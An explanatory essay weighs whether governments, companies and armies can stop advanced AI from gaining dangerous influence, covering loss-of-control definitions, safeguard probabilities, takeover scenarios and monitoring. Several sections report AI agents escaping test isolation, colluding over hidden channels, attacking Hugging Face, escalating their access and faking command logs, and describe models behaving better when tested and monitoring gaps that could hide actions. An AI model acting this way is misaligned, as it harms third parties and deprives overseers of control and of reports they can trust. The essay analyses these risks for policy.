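# Whether human institutions and political will can prevent advanced AI from gaining dangerous influence

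## The question and the steps on which control depends

Governments, companies and professions already keep many dangerous technologies within limits. Researchers and politicians disagree about whether they can do the same for artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems may become more capable than the people who would have to restrain them. Some argue that powerful people and organisations would never tolerate an AI system that threatened their position. Others answer that competition, weak oversight and growing dependence on AI would keep them from acting in time.

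The disagreement is about dangerous influence, meaning power over events that AI systems hold and people can no longer correct or take back. An AI system that sets ticket prices for an airline has influence, but it isn't dangerous in this sense because the airline can overrule it or switch it off within hours.

Most of the literature uses a related term, "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, applies the term to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defines it slightly differently, as a situation in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and bases its emergency plans on the distinction between the two. In practice that distinction can disappear, because a government that refuses to make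 the extreme sacrifices recovery requires is left in the same position as if recovery were impossible. Other definitions vary more. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), some are based on control and others on oversight, and a few researchers seem to define the loss as the moment AI becomes more intelligent than people. Intelligence is a poor test of dangerous influence, though, because people may still be able to overrule a system far more intelligent than they are, and a mediocre system may already be beyond correction if a country cannot run without it.

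### How developers build and run AI models

An AI model is a large network of simple connected units. Developers train it by passing enormous amounts of data through it, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. Those strengths are called weights, and the finished model is in effect a file of numbers. Running the model means passing new input through the weights to produce an answer, code or an action on a computer. Developers increasingly run models as agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision.

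Training and running an AI model both need compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. As a result, only a small number of companies build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and these companies are fairly easy to find. Copies are harder to find, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall such an open-weight model after its release, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it where no one is monitoring.

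Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and they understand its inner workings poorly. A trained model may therefore pursue aims that its developers and users did not intend, which is called misalignment. Another worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) point out that each improvement would also speed up the next, with a risk of exponential growth. Institutions would then have less time to respond after the first sign of trouble.

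### Power taken and power handed over

AI systems could gain dangerous influence by taking it against human wishes. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the standard argument. A system that makes plans, and that models the world well enough to see what power does, will tend to find power useful for almost any objective. If its objective is bad, people will try to stop it, which gives it a reason to work against them. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to resist cleanup. An AI system resisting human control might copy itself, steal money, break into computers or persuade people to help. Carlsmith also stresses that a system seeking power is far from certain to get it, particularly when people are watching and have capable AI tools of their own.

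People could also simply hand power to AI systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI because they trust the results and because their competitors are doing the same. This could happen even if the AI is neither misaligned nor hostile. When it happens slowly, as AI replaces people in work, government and culture, it is called gradual disempowerment.

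How fast AI gains power does not depend only on whether it seizes that power or is handed it, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists speed and route as separate distinctions. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) roughly pairs the two, contrasting a sudden, overt takeover with a slow accumulation of smaller damage that weakens society until some event makes it collapse. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system might behave well for years after release because open power-seeking is not yet worth the risk of detection, and that it might gain most of its power peacefully by supplying goods and services that people want. To an outside observer that would look much like ordinary delegation, so a regulator who watches only for rebellion could miss it.

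The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. It drew on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover models released in 2026.

### Who could restrain AI

Developers come first because they decide what to train, release and switch off. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such commitments are voluntary, though a few governments have begun to turn some of them into law. Governments can also license models, restrict chip sales and use force. Courts can enforce laws, order a company to stop, or make it pay for harm afterwards. Voters choose governments every few years.

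Professional norms can work without outside enforcement. Scientists have largely avoided human cloning, and Carlsmith attributes this mainly to ethics rather than technical difficulty. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a similar taboo forming against research that makes AI more capable. Cloning shows that a research community can hold back, but AI researchers might not, because AI offers far larger profits than cloning ever did.

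### Control over a machine and control over what matters

Being able to shut an AI system down is only part of controlling it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize the literature for discussing loss of control at length without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the outcome was not already certain. This definition excludes the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, and winning a fair lottery, which nobody can do reliably.

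On this account, an individual, a company or humanity as a whole needs four things to be in control. It must be able to set goals and change them. It needs a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. It needs enough capacity, known in cybernetics as requisite variety, to cope with whatever disturbs its plans. The people and machines it relies on must have goals that fit well enough with its own.

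The definition separates control over an AI system from control over the things people care about. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI assistant, which it credited with the work of 700 agents. Klarna kept control of the assistant and could withdraw it at any time, but service in unusual cases got much worse and the company had to start hiring again. Courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence could likewise lose their ability to find the truth without any AI system gaining power over a court. Conversely, Chin and colleagues argue that humanity might keep control over what it values without directly controlling every AI system.

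Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant and at what level. The same failure can be a total loss for one party and recoverable for another. A company might lose control of one AI agent but keep control of its business, or a government might lose control of a company while other governments can still contain the damage.

This definition is so broad that a person who misses a train has lost some control. Such losses happen all the time, but they differ from dangerous influence because people can recover from them. Chin and colleagues also emphasize whether people can recover.

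### Means, will and time

People can restrain AI only if they have the means and the will, and act while restraint can still work. Evidence for one of these conditions is often taken as evidence for all three. Knowing that a data centre has an off switch, for example, is little help in predicting whether or when anyone would use it.

The means include legal powers, physical access to the chips and staff who understand what they are looking at. Determination during a crisis cannot supply missing means, just as it could not supply the lifeboats the Titanic lacked. Some means are lost permanently, as when a developer publishes a model's weights. Others remain but could be used only by doing great harm. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backup copies that people could destroy them all only by an extreme step such as shutting down the internet.

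The Challenger disaster of 1986 shows that people can have the means to prevent an accident but lack the will to use them. Engineers had recognized that a rubber seal could fail in the cold. NASA's managers could have waited for warmer weather, but they launched under pressure to keep to a schedule.

People with both the will and the means to control AI can still act too late. The right moment is hard to recognise because of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks useless or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. There may be a point after which restraining AI is no longer practicable, even if everyone wants it. If it takes visible harm to create the will, the means may be gone by the time the harm is plain enough.

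### The steps in order

Humanity has successfully sensed a global problem, decided what to do and intervened at least once. Scientists found that a family of industrial gases was thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban the gases, the bans worked, and the layer has gradually been recovering. For AI, intervening is the hard part, and it consists of several tasks that fall to different people.

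| Step | What has to happen | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone detects the danger, and the finding reaches people who can use it | Developers, outside evaluators, regulators |
| Decide | Enough people with power come to want restraint, and go on wanting it | Politicians, voters, executives |
| Hold back as a company | A developer delays or withholds a model at its own expense | Boards, executives, staff |
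| Escape the race | Competitors slow down together, so that the careful ones do not just fall behind | Rival developers, governments |
| Legislate | Binding rules reach the companies that would not volunteer | Legislatures, regulators, courts |
| Order a stop | An authority orders a shutdown, and the system really does stop | Governments, courts, data-centre operators |
| Agree with rivals | States accept common limits and can check that others keep them | Governments, inspectors |
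| Stay in charge | People can still overrule AI systems after society has come to rely on them | Everyone who delegates to AI |

### How the chances combine

If several independent steps must all succeed, their probabilities multiply. Five steps that each have an 80% chance of success have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of all succeeding. When either of two safeguards is enough to prevent harm, harm occurs only if both fail. Two independent safeguards that each work 60% of the time both fail 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). At least one therefore works 84% of the time, although each is less reliable than any of the five steps.

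Much of the disagreement over AI risk is about whether catastrophe requires several conditions to hold together or only one of them. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe follows only if six premises all hold, and each premise is given a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these gave a risk of about 5% by 2070, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in 2022. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts this with the view of the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that any one of several conditions could bring disaster. On Soares's view, avoiding disaster depends on a series of steps all going right.

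Cappelen and colleagues describe four layers of protection, any of which would be enough: scientific barriers to very powerful AI, a ban on building it, AI systems whose goals leave humanity alone, and oversight that reliably catches systems whose goals do not. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 90% per layer it falls to one in ten thousand, and at 10% it rises to about 66%. Moderate disagreements about each layer therefore produce very large disagreements about the outcome. Similarly, raising the chance of each step in the five-step chain from 80% to 90% raises the chance that the whole chain succeeds from 33% to 59%. The number of steps is also partly a matter of taste. Splitting the task into eight steps with an 80% chance each lowers the estimate to 17%, even with no new evidence.

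Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, take ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the safeguards have added nothing. Even a weak link can do much of this damage. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety engineering, separates a common cause that defeats two barriers at once, with probability *q*<sub>cc</sub>, from their remaining independent failures, *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>. The chance that both fail is then

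*q*<sub>cc</sub> + (1 − *q*<sub>cc</sub>) × *q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub>.

If the two barriers fail independently, each 1% of the time, both fail together in 1 of 10,000 cases. If a common cause also makes both fail in 1 of 1,000 cases, they fail together in about 11 of 10,000.

For AI, money is an obvious candidate for a common cause of failure. Dung and Mai, writing about technical methods for making AI safe, count an unwillingness to pay for safety among the conditions under which such methods fail. Money probably has an even stronger effect on institutions. Fear of falling behind can lead a company to release a model early, a legislature to weaken a bill and a state to refuse a treaty, all in the same year.

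Correlation makes backups less reliable, but it makes a chain of steps more likely to succeed as a whole. If five steps each have an 80% chance of success, all five succeed 33% of the time when they are independent and 80% of the time when they always succeed or fail together. One frightening incident, for example, might prompt companies, legislatures and rival states to act at the same time. Success at one step can also make another step fail. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops a powerful AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

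Control also does not require every step. A law that binds every developer makes any single company's voluntary restraint less important. A licensing rule can hold back a dangerous model before anyone has noticed what is wrong with it. A treaty matters less if no rival state can build a frontier model. A more realistic calculation therefore treats some steps as required and others as substitutes for each other. Suppose that noticing, deciding and staying in charge each have an 80% chance, and that restraint can come from either the companies or the law, each with a 60% chance. If all of these are independent, the chance of keeping control is 43%. If restraint had to come from both the companies and the law, the chance would be 18%.

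These percentages are illustrative, and they treat each step as something people do once. But people have to stay in charge year after year. A safeguard with a 99% chance of holding in any given year has only about a 60% chance of holding for fifty years.

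## Why powerful people and organisations might restrain AI

The optimistic argument is that the people who hold power now have both the means and the motive to restrain AI. Governments command armies and police forces, courts can freeze bank accounts and order companies to stop what they are doing, and data centres run on electricity that other people supply. AI systems begin with no property, vote or legal rights, and they can act in the world only through accounts, machines and jobs that people can refuse to give them. Presidents, generals and billionaires would lose the most if this arrangement ended, so they have the strongest reason to stop an AI system that threatened it. Optimists therefore expect them to act in time and win.

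The argument is appealing largely because it works even if nobody is wise or public-spirited and powerful people care only about keeping what they have.

### The self-interest of states

*Locked Down* (Leicht, 2026) recounts how the first nation states disarmed the warlords and aristocrats who could challenge them, then kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing each powerful new technology, from tanks and missiles to supercomputers. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, expects states to absorb frontier AI too. American officials have considered restricting open-weight models, limited some frontier models to trusted partners and moved control of AI policy towards the intelligence agencies. Leicht describes many of these moves as rushed and later partly reversed, but thinks officials are moving consistently towards more state control.

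This history is good evidence that a state won't leave a rival source of force in private hands. It is much weaker evidence that the state will restrain the technology's development, because states that took control of tanks and missiles went on to build them in large numbers.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to sign a contract with the US Department of Defense unless the department promised not to use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), the label would have forced Amazon, Google, Nvidia and other large firms to cut their ties with Anthropic, which sued. The government was plainly willing to endanger a leading AI company, as the optimists would predict, but it did so to remove limits on how it could use AI.

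Some leaders may want AI because it would free them from depending on other people. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove that check: an AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders, a model could have secret loyalties, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. In an essay covered by The Decoder (*Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly warned that a handful of people might operate a drone army without needing anyone else to cooperate. A leader with such ambitions would want the most capable systems available but would not want AI itself to take over, and would have to guess whether those systems were really loyal.

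Each state's interest in survival does not by itself produce a shared policy. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* (2026), an essay on international relations, discusses political scientist Nathan Sears's idea of "survival interdependence", in which each state's survival depends increasingly on what other states do. A government that restrains its own AI companies is still exposed to systems built abroad, so it may be reluctant to go first even if it wants restraint everywhere.

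### What an AI system can do without permission

Even if the powerful were slow to act, AI systems might find it hard to gain much power without their help. Katja Grace (2022) makes the most detailed case for this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival or its whole future). Grace compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can buy drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the knowledge earlier people built up, and from the banks and communications that let huge numbers of strangers cooperate. An AI system as clever as one person would need the same support. It could probably get most of the knowledge from the internet, but people decide whether to hire it, give it a bank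 account or listen to it.

The same reasoning makes sudden superweapons less likely. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. Grace concludes that we should not expect a system somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a whole society's research. The system would not necessarily grow rich either, because the money from its work would go to its owners.

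Grace also doubts that intelligence reliably beats money, allies and social standing. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than their voters. Grace separates the assumption that whoever has more control today will have an even larger share tomorrow from the assumption that the more intelligent side will increase its share even if it starts with less. If the first is true and the second false, people's share will grow, because they start with nearly all the control.

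Comparisons among people may reveal little about machines, since people are all fairly similar. Grace anticipates this objection and answers it with chess, where the human range is wide. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. This is a fair answer about the size of the human range, but it doesn't address an advantage no human has had, the ability to run as thousands of copies at once.

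Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* replies mainly that AI systems with roughly human abilities could still come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated. Grace's own account of human success supports this reply. If power comes from many minds pooling what they know, a large population of AI systems could have it too, and Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at both learning and coordinating. In Grace's view, systems that together slightly surpassed von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could. The disagreement is then largely about how much AI there will be. Paul Christiano, who co-invented the technique of training models on human feedback, thinks there could soon be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and surpass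 the best of them at almost everything (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

An incident in July 2026 showed that copies can cooperate without anyone's permission. OpenAI was testing agents in environments it intended to be isolated. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a hidden way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cotra also found that some agents had risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something useful. In a separate episode, OpenAI agents raised their own access privileges and attacked OpenAI's internal networks, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning,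 experts say* (2026).

The agents were trying to cheat on tests, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they gained money, allies or legal standing. The incident therefore does little to weaken Grace's point about social power, but it undermines her point about access, at least for computer networks, where a system can sometimes take access that people have refused it.

### Untrustworthy employees

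Grace also argues that employers have reasons to choose people over AI agents. People do not understand AI systems well enough to know what they value, and an employee whose aims are unknown is a bad risk even if the work looks good. A person using AI as a tool may also do nearly as well as an AI agent working alone, just as someone who needs a calculator is hardly worse at making a large financial decision than someone who can do the sums mentally. Where trust matters, Grace expects employers will often choose the person with the tool.

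This gives employers a selfish reason for caution, but competition can outweigh it. Grace allows that AI might be useful enough to be worth the risk. CBS News noted that less than two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing their most advanced models yet. One commenter on Grace's essay objected that if AI is better than a person at a task, two AI systems working together should beat a person working with one, particularly since they communicate faster.

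A system could also earn undeserved trust, like the one Carlsmith imagined that behaves well until openly seeking power is worth the risk. In a scenario from Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* (2026), a few alignment researchers report worrying signs in such a system, and its developer spends six extra weeks on safety before releasing it. The system takes over most jobs, and the people who still work use it as an adviser that does most of the real work. An employer's caution offers no protection here, because the system does excellent work by every ordinary test.

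Other people might hand over power knowingly. Even in the world Grace imagines, where everyone is suspicious of AI systems, there is a constant risk that persuasive systems will win power by presenting themselves as an oppressed minority. By December 2026, people in the industry were arguing openly about "handoverism", the idea of planning to let AI take charge. *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects their statements. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to retain control, and Jan Leike of Anthropic denies that there is a silent consensus for giving it up. But the news site Axios cited sources who described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Mowshowitz thinks that most companies and their leaders do not want a handover but have no better plan. The industry's views matter more to the optimistic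 argument than public opinion about AI does, because people in the industry would have to refuse AI systems access first.

### The comparison with corporations

Large corporations already have many of the features that make AI seem dangerous. They pursue goals that match human welfare only roughly, they seek power, and they can do far more than any individual. Grace takes the usual argument for AI catastrophe and replaces "AI" with "corporation". The resulting argument implies that corporations will probably destroy the future, which hardly anyone believes. People have serious trouble with corporations but have kept them more or less under control, so the original argument must be missing something.

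Grace suggests that corporations might differ from AI because they consist of people, who can rein them in, and because they may not be intelligent or coherent enough to take over. Anyone who relies on these differences has to show that AI really does differ in these ways, which the usual argument does not do.

The first difference is probably the most important. A company planning something monstrous needs staff to carry it out, and those staff can refuse, resign or go to the police. It also needs people as customers, so it could hardly profit from their extinction. A system made of AI agents might face neither limit. The comparison is therefore most reassuring about AI that works inside organisations full of people, and becomes less reassuring as companies replace those people with agents.

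Controlling corporations has also required more than the self-interest of powerful people. In the 19th and early 20th centuries, American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reject Grace's case more generally, contending that existing work already answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk avoids them. Grace herself considered existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but could not see how anyone would come to think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

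Grace also argues that taking over the world would require so many resources that it is a poor way to achieve almost any goal. If so, institutions would not have to be unbeatable, only strong enough that a takeover isn't worth attempting. A system with bad aims might then do better by working within the law. It is less clear how well this would work as a threat. Hegemon points out that deterrence requires an ability to hurt the other side, and doubts that the theory developed for nuclear-armed states applies to AI.

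### Taking control of an army

The optimists' position looks strongest on armed force. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026), a former company commander in the US military, accepts that AI agents escaping their test environments is serious, but does not accept that it foreshadows a military defeat of governments. He identifies three routes to such a defeat. AI could take control of existing weapons, manufacture its own, or persuade or frighten leaders into ordering their forces to stand down.

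The first route is difficult because US military aircraft, tanks and small arms are mostly locked up, need people to operate them and have no internet connection. The United States also has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons, and says that agents controlling the entire internet and power grid could have disabled virtually none of it. Even the drones the military calls AI-enabled mostly have human pilots, use narrow AI rather than frontier models, and need crews to launch them.

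An army could replace all this with equipment that AI controls, but armies change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The US nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, until 2019. Steckler accepts that AI might overcome any single obstacle, but he thinks a takeover is unlikely because AI would have to overcome so many, and because the world would grow more alert to the danger in the meantime.

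Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects that armies will have to adopt AI. Just as police officers need cars to catch criminals who drive, defenders will need AI to protect people from AI. Software companies already use it to find security flaws before attackers do. Auditors may come to need it against automated fraud, and police forces against assassins with intelligent drones. Eventually every army would depend wholly on AI for protection against other armies' AI. If developers in rival countries train their systems in similar ways, both sides' systems could be misaligned and might cooperate against both governments.

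Cotra's second scenario does not require misaligned AI. The leading AI companies are now within a few months of each other. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous lead in capability, and only the leader's own systems could defend anyone against its systems. Armies and police forces would then depend on one company, and if its AI obeyed the chief executive rather than the law, the chief executive would in effect control the state. A company could also keep its best models to itself and use them to design weapons. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders checking both. One reader replied that governments would be more likely to nationalise the companies first. That would fit Leicht's history, though it would leave the same power with fewer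 people.

Steckler and Cotra disagree mainly about time. The examples of horses and floppy disks show how an army behaves when it thinks delay is safe, but they are weaker evidence about an army that expects a rival to field forces it cannot stop. Even fear of a rival would not remove every delay, because building thousands of aircraft takes longer than updating software. The schedule also depends on how quickly AI advances. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), Patel gives Christiano's estimate as a one-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Armed forces could not replace most of their equipment that quickly, so a takeover on that schedule would have to rely on newly made weapons or on Steckler's third route, influencing the people who give the orders, against which a helicopter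 with no internet connection offers little protection.

It is unclear how far armies already depend on AI. In March 2026 Emil Michael, a US defence undersecretary, said of Anthropic that "we are dependent on this one provider", but he was in a public dispute with the company and had reason to stress the point. Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), thought that language models were probably not yet doing mission-critical work, but predicts that AI will make up 99% of the workforce in the military, government and private sector within 20 years. If AI becomes that pervasive and powerful, he suggests, most technology companies forced to choose between their AI supplier and a Pentagon contract would drop the Pentagon. The government's threat against Anthropic works only as long as other companies would rather lose Claude than the government's business.

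### AI as a normal technology

Outside the military, the best-known case for confidence in institutions is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Many people who fear superintelligence assume that very capable systems will inevitably gain power, so they focus on giving those systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing, but think that people can prevent them from turning into power.

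People who expect restraint mainly argue that organisations adopt technology slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. Hospitals that adopted a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, found that it missed two-thirds of cases despite good results in its developer's tests. Such failures make buyers and regulators careful. An AI system has to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important decisions, so one that steals to finish a simple errand quickly will not be given control of a factory.

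Competition can still make companies careless, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that regulating particular industries can deal with this. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo did better than its more aggressive rivals Cruise and Uber. But they admit that social media companies adopted recommendation algorithms with little regard for safety, and that regulators were slow to act, partly because it was hard to prove which harms the algorithms had caused. Gradual loss of human influence to AI would probably be at least as hard to trace.

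The argument depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that AI alone will rarely be much better than people using AI. It already is in chess, where a person can hardly improve on the machine's move. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important tasks to resemble chess in this way, but Christiano argues that AI has already automated mathematics and is starting to automate AI research. The second assumption is that dangerous systems must be adopted before they can affect the world. The essay explicitly excludes military AI, so it does not answer Cotra's account of armies that cannot risk adopting AI slowly.

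The incidents of 2026 contradicted the second assumption, even though no army was involved, because OpenAI's agents did damage during testing, before any customer had decided to trust them. In AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they paid too little attention to the dangers of development and testing and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They now call for investment in controls that limit what agents can do, and for making companies liable for their agents' actions.

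They maintain that their central expectation has held up, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. The public reaction was fierce. The investigation partly supports their claim. Cotra reports that agents faked the record of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts, in what seemed to be small and fairly obvious trials. But the investigators could not rule out more extensive faking, which might have been harder to detect.

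The 2025 essay held that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policies. In the latest statement of the position, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace of adoption. They regard institutions as a source of stability, but say that they need serious reform and that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". This is not a straightforward reversal, because adapting to a technology is a broader task than controlling it. But it does make slow adoption look less like a safeguard in itself and more like time in which people must reform institutions.

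### When the argument would succeed

Powerful people will defend themselves only against a danger they can see. In Grace's picture of a world that keeps hostile AI in check, AI systems remain weak mainly because everyone understands that they want power. People could see the danger in the Hugging Face attack, but they can't see it in a system that waits and behaves well. Christiano expects that if development goes as fast as possible, governance will probably miss the danger until it is too late.

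Restraint also requires enough powerful people to agree that an AI system is a threat. A president may see it as one while the company that built it sees a product and a general sees the only defence against a rival. Within a country, a government that is convinced can force a company to comply even if the company disagrees, as long as the government does not depend on it. No one has that authority over governments, so a few leaders who expect AI to serve them personally could be enough to keep development going.

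Finally, they have to act while they can still refuse AI without losing too much. Steckler's point about locked hangars and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption is slow are reasons to think this period could be long. But if an army comes to rely on AI for protection against other armies' AI, switching it off would risk defeat. Self-interest, which was supposed to make powerful people restrain AI, would then give them a reason to leave it running even if they no longer trusted it.

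## Noticing a dangerous system in time

Powerful people can act against a dangerous AI system only after somebody tells them about it, and at first almost everyone who could tell them works for the company that built it. The danger might appear as a strange test result or a few lines in a log. An engineer has to recognise it, a manager has to take it seriously, and someone has to report it to an executive, a regulator or the public. News of the danger may never get that far, either because nobody noticed it or because those who did kept it to themselves.

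Customers, academics and journalists can examine only released models, but companies use their newest models internally first. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and staff who used the most capable one estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If such a model were misaligned, it could spoil safety research or tamper with its successor's training before its own release.

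### Capability tests and monitoring

To detect danger, developers first test a model on tasks such as finding security flaws or doing AI research, and compare its performance with a threshold above which they have promised stronger safeguards. A good score proves that the model can do the task, but a poor score is harder to interpret because the model might do better with more time, better tools or more reason to try.

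Tests also become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's latest risk report, points out that the company's best tests of research ability have saturated: models already score so high that further progress hardly shows. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed that the risk was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

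Small choices in a test's design also affect its results. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to the company itself, scores can change when testers switch from open questions to multiple choice, and single questions miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment.

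Monitoring covers what models do the rest of the time. Software records the steps an agent takes, often including its written reasoning, and another AI model reads the records and passes suspicious ones to a person. Some monitors can block an action, while others only review it afterwards. A company can monitor an internal model from its first day, long before outsiders know the model exists, so monitoring could give the earliest warning.

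The weakness of monitoring is that a gap in it looks just like good behaviour. Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in its automated screening, which bore on its rating of chemical and biological risks, had gone unnoticed there for eleven months. METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system in July and August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

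### The Hugging Face incident as a test of detection

The dates of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents come mainly from two Fortune articles, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | The activity that led up to the breach began |
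| 8 to 13 July | The agents carried out the main attack, which peaked from 11 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledged this publicly |
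| 27 July | Hugging Face published its technical timeline |
| 28 July | OpenAI added details, including break-ins to accounts on other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis |

The accounts differ slightly on dates, but the differences don't affect the order of discovery. The earlier article dates the start of the attack to 9 July, and the later one dates Hugging Face's technical report to 29 July.

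Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. According to a bipartisan letter to OpenAI, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), Hugging Face had already detected and disrupted the intrusion and started investigating it by the time the two companies were in contact. OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. OpenAI's alert of 19 July also came after that disclosure, so it is unknown how long OpenAI would have taken if Hugging Face had missed the attack or not disclosed it.

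OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Its monitoring did not warn the researchers running the test, and the models lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The agent that led the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Supervision was therefore weak on a kind of model that outsiders cannot examine.

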